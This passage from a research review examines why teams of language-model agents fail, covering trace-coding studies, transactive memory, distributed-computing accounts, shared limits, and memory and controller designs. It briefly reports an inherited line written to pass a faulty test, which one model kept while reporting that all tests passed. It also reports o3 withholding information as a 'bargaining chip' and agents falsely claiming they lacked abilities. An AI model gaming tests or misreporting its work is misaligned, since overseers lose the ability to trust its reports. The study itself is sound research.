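The AppWorld run in which the supervisor looked for an access token among the stored passwords met all four conditions. The question is what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should provide. The answer is the token that the service's login returns, not a password.

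| System and model | Traces coded | Traces that qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, GPT-4o | 53 | 28 | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Claude | 47 | 4 | 9% |
| MetaGPT, Qwen | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 86 | 0 | 0% |
| AppWorld, GPT-4o | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| HyperAgent, Claude | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 242 | 39 | 16% |

All 242 traces had at least one of MAST's labels for failures between agents, but only 39 qualified. Ishfaq and Melo also excluded 258 AG2 traces as structurally unsuitable, after examining eight of them in a pilot and finding that none qualified. In these traces, an assistant works on a mathematics problem with a partner that only runs its code, so there is no teammate whose knowledge it could misjudge. With the AG2 traces included, 39 of 500 traces qualified, or about 8%.

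The other coded traces failed for various reasons. Many CodeLlama runs consisted largely of repeated prompts and circular exchanges. In one ChatDev run, the user asked for a program with a text interface, but the programmer agent built one with windows and buttons. One of ChatDev's own settings specified a graphical design, so the mismatch may not have been a misunderstanding. Ishfaq and Melo coded this trace and the other 12 ChatDev traces as ambiguous, then stopped coding that system.

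The 16% is a rough estimate of the share of failures that concern teammates. It could be too low, because a trace could involve such an error and still be too ambiguous to make a good question. If all 21 ambiguous traces involved one, the share would be 25%. The 16% could also be too high, because some of the traces that qualified fit the concepts poorly. In one, a MetaGPT coder wrote a clock time where cron, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, expects a whole number from 0 to 23. Part of the expected answer is that the tester should have checked the format before testing the schedule. But the coder's mistake was about cron, and an agent working alone could have made it.

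Two coders agreed on 17 of 18 traces in the pilot, which gives a kappa of 0.92. They agreed on all eight AG2 traces, whose structure made them easy to code, and on nine of the other ten.

Nearly three-quarters of the qualifying traces came from GPT-4o in MetaGPT. A weak model may fail before its beliefs about a teammate matter, and if so, the concepts would cover more failures as models improve. Ishfaq and Melo warn against drawing conclusions about the models, because the tasks and the mix of failures also differed. They found 28 more suitable cases in a pool of 103 traces from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with a central coordinator, though one person selected them. They also trained a small model on the first 39 questions, but the training barely changed it, so that experiment can't show whether such training helps.

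### Debates and agents with private documents

Two taxonomies from October 2026 are based on very different kinds of agent teams. Pitre and colleagues studied debates, in which each agent answers alone and then reads the others' answers and explanations. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, each agent has its own documents, tools and passwords, and can find out what the others have only by looking at a list of agents or sending a message.

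Pitre and colleagues automated most of the work. A language model summarized each failed debate and proposed three to eight short descriptions of what went wrong. The model sorted the descriptions into six categories that the researchers had chosen in advance, and software grouped the ones that didn't fit to suggest new labels. As a check, people described the failures in 200 debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they named matched one of its detailed labels. Four of the labels closely resemble the concepts.

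| Label | Failed debates | Share of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor information sharing | 29 | 0.9% |
| Agents interpret the task differently | 98 | 3.1% |
| Tool result or evidence ignored or not shared | 300 | 9.3% |
| Roles or access rights cause missing information or poor coordination | 393 | 12.2% |

A debate can have several labels, so these four together apply to between 12% and 26% of the failures. Agents stuck to a wrong framing after a correction in 62% of failed debates. This is a failure of the group, but an agent can make the same mistake even when it knows exactly what the others think.

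*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs. Several of the modes are errors about which agent has what. Agents in some of the paper's scenarios have conflicting interests, but 374 of the 488 scenarios are cooperative. Software and analysis agents tagged the runs, and people checked the most consequential tags against logs of what each agent had done. With the logs, the researchers could test claims such as "I have no access", which they could not have done from the messages alone.

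| Mode | What happens | Nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|
| Silent lead | The lead agent never contacts a listed agent that has material the task needs | No clarification sought |
| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts another only if the task names what the other has | None |
| Undiscovered capability | An agent reports that it can't do something it can do | None |
| Misdirected request | An agent asks another about its own material instead of the other's | No clarification sought |
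| Confident false missing | An agent declares a document unavailable when a listed agent has it | None |

All five fit transactive memory closely. In one run, the lead agent had to draft a fee letter, which sets out a lender's charges, and reported that the commitment letter was not available for review. The communications analyst had that letter, but the lead had contacted none of the three other agents. In another run, the only other agent had the zoning rules that the lead described as missing.

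The mistake can also lie with the agent that has the resource. In a task that required a recent football result, one agent's web browsing tool was blocked, and it told the others that it couldn't look anything up. It could have reached the web with a typed command, as another agent did in a different run. This is another example of the metamemory problem, because a directory of who can do what is of little use if an agent is wrong about its own abilities.

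In the paper's own comparison, seven of the 20 modes have no counterpart in MAST, including three of the five above. MAST's low count for errors about who knows what may therefore partly reflect the systems its builders studied. Grounded theory produces only categories that occur in the data, and agents that share a workspace have few chances to overlook each other's private documents. Lists of failures from deployed systems can have a similar gap. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites several, with entries such as timeouts, endless loops and failed tools. Hardly any entries concern another agent's knowledge, perhaps because many of the systems have only one agent.

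The boundary study also helps address the age of MAST's data, which comes from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer runs used models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so better models have not eliminated errors about who has what. The study reports which failures occur but doesn't estimate how common each one is, so five modes out of 20 can't be read as a quarter of the failures.

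### One transcript or separate contexts

If the concepts are right, errors about teammates should be rare when all agents read one transcript and common when each has its own context. MAST's labels seem to show the opposite. Ishfaq and Melo counted 258 of the 429 AG2 traces (60%) on two sets of mathematics problems as having a label for a failure between agents. In those runs, the assistant and its partner share one conversation. AppWorld and HyperAgent keep their agents' contexts separate, but only 12 of their 60 traces (20%) have such a label.

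Three of the 60 traces from AppWorld and HyperAgent had labels that concerned a teammate's knowledge or intentions, compared with none of the eight AG2 traces that Ishfaq and Melo examined. Under this narrower criterion, the direction of the difference fits the prediction. But this barely tests the prediction, because the AG2 assistant's partner only ran code. The result would probably have been the same if the two had separate contexts.

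The debates are a better test, because several agents with their own opinions read each other's answers. Poor information sharing appeared in fewer than 1% of the failures, as the prediction implies. The label for roles and access rights was more than ten times as common. It covers both cases in which some agents could see material that others couldn't and ordinary problems with the division of labour, and Pitre and colleagues don't separate the two.

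*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* provides the strongest support. The study varied how much the task revealed about who had the missing documents. Lead agents had a list of agents available in every case, but they tended to contact the others when the task named the documents those agents had, and not otherwise. This resembles the test proposed for the phone login, which adds one line telling the supervisor who has the documentation.

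The agents' messages suggest two reasons for the silence. Some leads considered the other agents and dismissed them. One wrote that they had "no role in this deliverable", which is a wrong entry in its directory. Other leads seem never to have considered them. In 46 runs without any messages, leads using OpenAI's Codex software didn't mention the listed agents at all. A more accurate list would help a lead that had misjudged the other agents, but not one that never looked at the list.

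These errors may not have lowered the teams' scores much. The lead that never asked for the commitment letter scored 0.74 out of 1, and the one that overlooked the zoning rules scored 0.91. In the same scenario, runs in which the lead reached every specialist scored higher on average, but the difference shrank when the researchers compared only leads running on the same software. The small effect is partly due to the scoring, which is based on the final document. A long document from a silent lead can satisfy most of the criteria.

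The HiddenBench and CooperBench results suggest that the prediction needs rewording. A common transcript protects a team only if the important information gets into it, and even then agents may not act on it.

A proper test would run the same team on the same tasks under both arrangements, with annotators who don't know which arrangement produced each trace. Mediratta and colleagues came close when they gave two coding agents both programmers' requests, but they also changed the agents' instructions.

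## Other explanations for the same failures

A failure can fit one of the four concepts and still have another cause. An agent may know what a teammate needs and not send it. Two agents may be right about each other's work and still overwrite the same file. An agent that leaves a fact out of a message might also have left it out of its final answer if it had worked alone.

### Agents that understand and still don't help

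*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which an agent gains nothing by withholding information. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, each starting with a different subset of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two open tasks, which need four pieces each, and earns $10,000 for every task it completes. A public list shows who currently has each piece. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps its copy. The instructions tell all the agents to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

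The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. Software that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues then automated requests and replies separately. With automatic requests, agents only had to decide whether to send what others asked for. With automatic replies, they only had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the 204. The last two columns are calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

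| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Explicit protocol | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |

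When software answered the requests, o3 did almost as well as possible, so it could play the game. Its low score came from how it responded to other agents' requests. It explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining in about 39% of its private notes, while Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A mistake about who knows what can't explain this, because the public list was accurate and the holder could see from each request what the other agent lacked.

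The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. Automating the requests lowered its score from 50% to 17%, which should not have happened if unwillingness to share were its only problem. In the ordinary game, it had answered about 95% of requests. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and the number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents.

The explicit protocol stated the best policy in three short instructions. The payment gave the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that play badly and payments help models that withhold. The results for o3 fit this conclusion, but GPT-5-mini, which they class as a withholder, gained more from the protocol than from the payment. The protocol included an instruction to answer requests, so it addressed withholding as well as bad play. It could also have corrected a misunderstanding.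 An agent that bargains in a game without trade misunderstands its task, and the concept of a shared mental model covers that error.

These models date from 2025. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models in small teams where a scripted teammate causes a problem. Its closer study of six models covered tasks where a teammate needed help that nobody had asked for. In 88 of the 91 failures, the model did not notice the need. When models did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs, so unwillingness explains few of these failures.

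It may explain more when an agent takes over another agent's work. The leading models passed 97% of these tasks when they started the work themselves, but 81% when they inherited it from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record. In one case, the weaker model had added a line that returned a wrong answer to pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

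For the phone login, the two explanations predict different responses to a direct question. A willing phone agent would give the username format if asked. The supervisor never asked, so the trace can't show whether the phone agent would have answered.

### Outdated copies and conflicting edits

Distributed computing is the study of separate machines that work together by exchanging messages. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that agent teams have the same basic structure. Each agent has only its own context, works at the same time as the others, communicates through messages and can fail. This structure should produce conflicting edits and outdated information, whatever the agents believe about each other.

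They gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks. Some sets of subtasks were mostly independent, while in others many subtasks had to wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, limits how much faster *n* agents can be than one:

- speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time. Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* is 0.9, but at most 1.2 times as fast when *p* is 0.2. As the law predicts, teams gained most on independent subtasks and almost nothing on the most dependent ones.

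When agents chose their own subtasks, they edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were finished. None of this happened when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. The median number of test failures was 19 for self-organizing teams and 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. The median self-organizing team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned subtasks.

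A psychologist could describe the same conflicts as mistakes about what a teammate is doing. Assigning the subtasks gave each file one writer and also told the agents who was doing what, so the experiment doesn't separate the two accounts. A delay that the psychological concepts don't predict is better evidence that the computing account adds something. Agents with fixed assignments waited a median of 2.6 seconds per round for the slowest member, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organizing teams, which could pass unfinished work to whoever was free.

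Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Computers exchange messages in fixed formats, and theories of distributed computing usually assume well-defined kinds of failure. Agents write in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and they can send fluent messages that are wrong.

### How every agent can be right and the team wrong

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) shows how a team can break a rule even though each agent acts correctly on what it can see. Suppose the web shop can pay out only $10 more in refunds today.

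1. The database agent reads the allowance, which is $10.
2. The payments agent reads it too and also finds $10.
3. The database agent approves a $6 refund, which is within the limit.
4. The payments agent approves another $6 refund, which is within the limit it read.

The shop has now paid out $12. The rule limits the total, which neither agent controls. Heng proposes giving the allowance an owner, such as a program that checks the balance and subtracts the refund in a single step. The second refund would then fail. Giving each agent its own $5 would also protect the limit, but neither agent could then approve a $6 refund.

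A team can also fail when all its agents have stated their requirements. Suppose every agent must use either the old or the new format for order numbers:

- The database and payments agents must use the same format.
- The payments agent and the coordinator must use the same format.
- The database agent and the coordinator must use different formats, so that they can compare the two.

Each pair of agents can meet its own requirement, and any two of the requirements are compatible. But all three cannot be met together, because the first two force the database agent and the coordinator to use the same format, and the third forbids it. Heng applies a theorem from database research to show that checking pairs is enough if the agents' overlaps form a tree, as they do when everyone reconciles only with one coordinator. If the overlaps form a loop, as they do here, pairwise checks can miss a contradiction.

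Heng tested this on matching terms between several technical vocabularies. One agent that saw all the proposed matches left no hidden contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw only one pair of vocabularies, contradictions remained in nine tasks. Checking each pair separately found none of them, while checking the whole network found them in all nine tasks. Removing the contradictions made the matches slightly less accurate because the agents deleted more than they needed to.

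Another experiment gave each team a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs. Showing the agents the current count lowered the median from 70 commands to 29, but four of five teams still went over. When software refused the 21st command, no team could exceed the limit. Heng concludes that giving agents information is not enough and that a shared limit needs an owner.

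However, giving the agents information removed most of the excess. The remaining violations also do not clearly show agents acting correctly on what they saw. An agent that sees a count of 20 and runs another command is ignoring the limit, unless a teammate's command changed the count at that moment. Poor instruction following could explain this just as well as missing ownership does.

The evidence about outdated copies is cleaner. In a customer-service test, the researcher changed an account after the agent had read it, and the agent acted on the old figure in all ten runs. Software that checked for such changes prevented all ten errors. The agent was dealing with a simulated customer, so the error did not require a mistaken belief about another agent.

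### One agent losing its own instructions

Some apparent team failures may happen because a long context makes a single agent less reliable. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave a small open-weight model 100 arithmetic problems, twice each, with different amounts of irrelevant text before the question. The instructions at the top required the answer on a final line in a fixed format.

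With about 63,000 tokens in its context, the model left out the required line in 51 of 200 responses, but it gave the right number in 47 of those 51. Its arithmetic error rate hardly changed with context length, at 5.5% with almost no extra text and 6% with the most.

In a team, another agent or program might be waiting for that line. The trace would show that the agent worked out the answer but didn't pass it on, which an annotator could label as withheld information. The same explanation could apply to the HyperAgent run in which the Navigator found the cause of a bug but left it out of its message. A developer could check this by giving the agent the same long context without any teammates and asking for a final report. If the agent still left out the diagnosis, the failure would not depend on a team.

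This explanation doesn't account for all the failures, because single agents with all the information did much better than teams in HiddenBench and on the sepsis task in *Aligning AI Teams*. Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, and paired it on each task with either a well-behaved teammate or one who caused a problem. Scores were 20 to 47 points lower with the difficult teammate, so the weakness is in how the models deal with that teammate rather than in the task or in conversation generally.

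### Two copies with the same transcript

Suppose two copies of one model have the same instructions and the same transcript, which includes every file and tool result either has seen. The transcript also states that both copies have all of it. Neither agent knows anything the other doesn't, so errors about who knows what should disappear, but several other failures could remain.

| Failure | Could it still happen? |
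|---|---|
| One agent needs a fact that only the other has | No |
| Both agents lack the same fact | Yes, and discussion can't supply it |
| Both agents make the same mistake | Yes |
| Both agents do a job, or neither does | Yes, because nothing distinguishes them |
| One returns a list and the other expects a dictionary | Yes, if the transcript doesn't settle the question and their outputs vary by chance |
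| An agent overlooks a fact in the transcript | Yes |

Heng proves that agents can't discover a fact they both lack by talking only to each other. Their conversation depends only on what they had already seen between them, so it can't reveal which of two possible situations they are in when both look the same. In one experiment, a model had to name the latest version of a setting from a log with the last event hidden. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Results with longer reasoning, a second agent that checked the answer, and a vote over five answers were all statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When given one more sentence containing the missing fact, the model answered correctly 40 times out of 40.

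Duplicated work happens for the opposite reason, because the agents have too little private information. If two copies each independently decide to run a test with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one runs it is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 50%. If their outputs don't vary at all, they always make the same choice. Privately telling one copy "you are agent 1" would solve this if both also knew that agent 1 runs the tests.

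Private context is therefore necessary for errors about who knows what, but some differences between agents help a team divide its work. The identical transcripts would also diverge as soon as one agent opened a file, unless the software copied every result to both agents.

The thought experiment also leaves less for the psychological concepts to explain. Most of the remaining failures could come from computing problems or from one model's weaknesses. Diffusion of responsibility is an exception, because an agent may be less likely to run a test when it knows another agent could do so. A researcher could check this by giving an agent the same transcript with and without a sentence saying that a second agent also has the transcript.

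### An experiment to separate the accounts

The psychological and computing accounts often imply the same fix. Under either one, the supervisor would have had the information it needed if the phone agent had sent the username rule. The accounts differ most clearly in two situations. If agents take turns and nothing changes between turns, no copy can be outdated, so a failure to ask the right agent favours the psychological account. A conflict between agents that understand each other's work but act at the same moment favours the computing account.

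A researcher could build one task of each kind and try two remedies on both tasks. One remedy starts each turn with an accurate line about what every teammate knows and is doing. The other uses software to reject any action based on an outdated copy.

| Task | Accurate line about teammates | Rejection of outdated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Phone login, with agents taking turns | Should help | Should make no difference |
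| Refunds, with agents acting at the same time | Should help little, because either agent's next action makes the line outdated | Should help |

The rejection notice should say only "try again", because naming the agent that made the change would also correct a mistaken belief. A third group should receive an irrelevant line of the same length. If the remedies worked as predicted, the researcher could then apply them to ordinary programming tasks, where the cause of failure is unknown.

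Real failures may respond to both remedies. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested lead agents that kept working while their helpers ran. These leads often acted on partial results or finished before their helpers did, and their teams scored about six points lower than teams whose leads had to wait. Fuller instructions, which included a direction to collect every report first, also removed the gap. A developer who tried only one of these changes might have misjudged the cause.

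### One agent or several at the same cost

Teams usually use more computation than a single agent, which can hide what they lose through poor coordination. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should do at least as well if it has all the information and uses it perfectly. Let *C* be the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it. An agent with *C* could write *M* itself and then answer from that, so

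- lowest possible error using *C* ≤ lowest possible error using *M*

The test used questions that require several facts, and a single agent and each team had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
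| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither arrangement allowed useful reasoning. At 10,000, debate nearly matched the single agent, while agents working in sequence still did worse. The models are now outdated, and the agents had no tools or private information, so there was little for a team to divide.

But when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the single agent's context with random ones, agents working in sequence did better than it did. This fits the argument, which assumes that the single agent can use everything in its context.

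Anchan and Sen use this idea to predict when dividing a task should help. In their model, a single agent becomes less reliable as its context grows. A team can give each step to a fresh agent, but loses some information at every handoff. They measure reliability as −log(1 − chance of failure), because these losses add up from step to step. In an invented example about checking a ledger, each earlier step in a single agent's context adds 0.002 to the loss at the current step, and each handoff costs 0.0215. Over *L* steps,

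- the single agent's extra loss is 0.001 × *L* × (*L* − 1)
- the team's handoff loss is 0.0215 × (*L* − 1)

The team does better when *L* is at least 22 steps. The researchers measured both kinds of loss for a small model on a real ledger task and predicted that a team of agents taking five steps each would do better from about 10 steps on. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with the same reasoning budget per step. The researchers didn't test anything shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover near 10 steps is unconfirmed.

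On long programming tasks, Samway and colleagues found that teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. They didn't test a single agent with the same budget. Helpers were used most efficiently when they explored how a program behaved before the lead wrote any code. A strong lead with cheap helpers exploring in this way achieved 47.5% of the gain of a team of only strong agents, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the cheap helpers wrote code instead, the team scored below a single agent.

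In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team in which each agent saw only one floor of a two-floor task met both performance targets in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for a single agent. The team was also faster. The comparison doesn't establish that the two used equal resources, but it suggests that limiting what each agent sees can help when the parts of a task are fairly separate.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

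Stronger models seem to lose much less performance than weaker ones when they go from working alone to working with a well-behaved teammate. On tasks they could solve alone, the five leading models Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored about 97% with such a teammate, while the seven open-weight models averaged about 81%. Part of each shortfall from 100% may be chance, because the researchers ran the single-agent version only once, and a model that passed by luck would tend to do worse the next time.

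The leading models also did far better than the open-weight models when a teammate had the deciding fact but didn't realize it mattered, passing 88% of these tests compared with 30%. But Mediratta and colleagues found that the gap was still large for Claude Opus 4.8 in software teams where both members have to write compatible code. Success in a short conversation may therefore not carry over to long projects.

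More reasoning improves teamwork only modestly. Raising the reasoning effort increased the overall teamwork score of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered the score of the sixth. General ability also predicts teamwork imperfectly, since models with almost the same ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Yadav and colleagues found no clear relation between ability and cooperation (r = 0.16), but their sample of eight models is too small to rule one out.

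In negotiations, stronger models can be worse teammates. When the leading models worked alone with all the information, they found the best joint deal every time. They found it 84% of the time with an ordinary teammate, and 14% of the time with one that threatened to walk away. They nearly always asked what the teammate needed, but then accepted a deal that was worse for the team as a whole in 81% of runs.

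## Design changes the concepts suggest and how they performed

A design change can raise a team's success rate without confirming the concept behind it, as pasting the phone documentation into the supervisor's instructions did. A trial supports a concept only if developers target one particular error, leave the rest of the team as it was, and find in the logs that the error became rarer. Few trials meet these conditions, because developers usually change several things at once.

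### Records of what each agent does well

If agents ask the wrong teammate or ask nobody, the obvious remedy is to write the directory down. LLMA-Mem, the memory system presented in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, does this automatically while a team works through a long series of tasks. It keeps three kinds of record:

- Episodic memory describes each past task, including what the agents did, how it turned out and a few lessons.
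- Procedural memory contains general strategies that the software extracts from several similar successes.
- Transactive memory contains a profile of each agent and a list of which combinations of agents suit which kinds of task.

An agent's profile lists its specialities, estimated skill at each type of task, history with each teammate and overall success rate. After every task, the software recalculates the success rate, which is the share of attempted tasks that succeeded. If the web shop's payments agent had succeeded at 15 of 20 tasks, its profile would show 75%.

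This directory records what agents are good at more than what information they have. It could show the coordinator that the payments agent is good at refunds, but not that the agent has read the current refund limit. Also, if the software credits every member with the team's result, agents that always work together will have identical success rates, which can't help anyone choose between them.

The researchers tested LLMA-Mem with four models on coding, research and database tasks, 100 of each. Each task's score averaged a grade for the result and a grade for communication. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, the long-run average was 0.3 to 5.9 points out of 100 higher than for teams with no memory. In the other, it was 0.6 points lower. The mean gain was about 1.5 points. The results table has no margins of error, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

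None of the published comparisons tests the transactive part alone. The researchers varied only how agents share memory and how often the software turns past tasks into strategies. They say the system consults the profiles when it plans, but the prompts printed in the paper include only past experiences and strategies. Those two kinds of memory could therefore account for the whole gain.

A comparison on coding tasks with Qwen3-32B offers indirect evidence. Teams scored 49.4 when each agent kept all its memories private, 48.6 when the agents shared everything, 46.9 when they shared strategies and team records but kept their task histories private, and 48.0 when they had no memory. Sharing the directory didn't help here, but the shared strategies may have lowered the score. The researchers suggest that strategies learned in one role mislead agents in another.

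A better test would swap the names on two agents' profiles and change nothing else. If the team uses the profiles, it should give work to the wrong agents and do worse.

LLMA-Mem uses fewer tokens than the two other memory systems in the study because it gives agents short strategies instead of long histories. The reported savings are up to 171.7%. Savings can't exceed 100%, so this probably means that the system that used the most tokens used about 2.7 times as many as LLMA-Mem.

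### Shared stores that go by the name of transactive memory

An agent can use a directory to find out whom to ask, or it can read the content directly from a shared store without needing to know who has it. In Wegner's blackout example, the directory is your knowledge that your partner can find the candles, while a shared store would be a note on the fridge with the candles' location. Two systems described as transactive memory are mostly shared stores.

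In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a searchable collection of successful runs by at least 34 models. The software cuts each run into overlapping pieces of up to five steps and indexes each piece by the task, the steps just before it and what the agent could see at that moment. Another agent working on a new task can decide at any step to search for a similar situation, and it receives a piece showing what an earlier agent did next.

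In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, access to the collection raised the average success rate from 47% to 55%. The rate rose to 64% with a ranking program trained to predict which pieces would help. The gain was much smaller in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. Success there rose from 18% to 20%, equivalent to two more of the 88 tasks, and better ranking did not raise it further. In the runs where Kim and colleagues measured token use, agents used 11–34% fewer tokens per success, not counting the work of building the collection.

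The agents using the collection work alone, so they have no teammate whose knowledge they could misjudge. The closest thing to a directory is in the ranking program, which factors in the standard benchmark scores of the model that produced each run. This resembles the credibility sign on Lewis's scale, since it concerns whose work to rely on. But runs by weaker models also helped stronger ones, and the difference in ability had little effect on the benefit.

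In CoThinker, the system in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, six agents discuss a problem that they can all see. After each round, a language model summarizes what they agree on and what remains open, and every agent reads the summary before the next round. A section of the summary called the "expertise directory" lists what each agent contributed. It is a directory in a limited sense, but the agents rarely need it because the summary already contains the important content.

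The researchers tested the system with and without the summary on a set of mathematics problems. The summary raised Qwen3-30B's score by 5.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.2 and GPT-5-Nano's by 6.4. They found that the two GPT models often refused to write out their intermediate reasoning, which left little to summarize. The whole system beat single agents on most reasoning tasks with older Gemini models but did worse than a plain single agent at following instructions. It also used about 20 times as many output tokens.

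Both systems may be useful, but neither result is evidence for or against the idea that agents fail because they don't know whom to ask.

### Asking for facts that nobody has mentioned

A directory is little help in a hidden profile, so somebody has to ask for unshared facts in general. Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues built, does this with a controller that directs the discussion but never answers the question itself. Each round has five steps:

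1. Every agent gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. The software measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and whether the last message added evidence. It also checks whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence.
3. The controller chooses a request. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, share a new fact, or contribute evidence after saying little.
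4. The software chooses the speaker. Challenges and explanations go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other requests go to the agent that has spoken least.
5. The chosen agent writes one message, which all the others read.

The discussion ends when the controller calls a vote, a stopping rule applies, or the agents run out of rounds. Choosing the quietest agent follows closely from research on hidden profiles, because an agent that has said little is more likely to have a fact it hasn't shared.

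On HiddenBench, averaged over 12 models, teams directed by a controller with simple fixed rules were right 83% of the time. Teams speaking in a fixed order were right 26% of the time, and agents that had all the facts but no discussion were right 70% of the time.

Much of this gain may come from the instructions. Consilience tells its agents to share relevant evidence and to state clearly when a fact rules out an option. The paper doesn't establish that the agents speaking in a fixed order had the same instructions. Li and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything doubled their accuracy on three of these tasks, and the exchange-then-decide protocol produced large gains without a controller.

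Babu and colleagues also removed one type of request at a time. Removing requests addressed to quiet agents lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, removing requests for new facts lowered it by 3.8, and removing challenges lowered it by 1.2. Removing requests to explain a disagreement made no difference. We would expect this order if unshared facts are the main problem, but each test covered only 65 tasks, so 4.6 points is about three tasks. Choosing the speaker carefully mattered less. When the researchers compared each choice with the best possible speaker, taking turns did about as well as Consilience's method.

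The evidence on when to stop is mixed. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the software chose at random among requests it classified as acceptable. Two controllers that averaged three to five rounds succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 83% for two that averaged nearly ten. On the travel-planning tasks, however, a language model acting as controller scored 67% when it could call an early vote and 62% when it could not.

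Consilience also has a statistical safeguard. Before the team acts on a request, the software tries out every available request from the same point and scores the resulting discussion, with lower scores being better. A request's regret is

- regret = score after this request − lowest score after any request

The software uses earlier discussions to calculate a limit on regret, which is how much worse the controller's choice scores than the best alternative. Regret should stay within this limit at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If a choice's regret exceeds the limit, the software replaces the choice with the best alternative. The guarantee covers only the software's own score at each step, so a discussion can satisfy it at every step and still end in a wrong answer.

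The safeguard seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy. Without it, the rule-based controller's average for the same 12 models is 82%, calculated from the paper's tables, though the two sets of runs may not cover exactly the same tasks. With four agents and four possible requests, the safeguard also raises the number of model calls per round from five to at least 20 (four for trial messages and 16 for updated sets of beliefs). A developer could probably get most of the benefit by asking each agent in turn for a fact that nobody has mentioned.

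### Giving agents the same picture of the task

Developers have tried to prevent mismatched work by writing better assignments. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post by Anthropic's engineers, describes a system in which a lead agent divides a research question among subagents that search at the same time. In early versions, the lead gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. In response, the engineers had the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

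On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The test compared the whole team with a single agent, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving the subagents fuller assignments.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in the same month that assignments are not enough. Its post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* imagines two subagents building parts of a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it, because each makes design decisions that its instructions didn't settle. Cognition recommends giving an agent the full trace of earlier work instead of selected messages and, where possible, having one agent do the work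 in sequence. The post gives examples but no measurements.

The two companies disagree less than the titles suggest. The parts of a program have to fit together, which is often not true of the parts of a research question. Anthropic's post, too, describes most coding as a poor fit for teams of agents because its parts depend on each other.

The ParallACT experiment is the closest test of full-context handoffs. Pairs of agents did much better when each agent saw both programmers' requests. But the instructions also differed between the two conditions, and the agents saw each other's requests, not their full traces.

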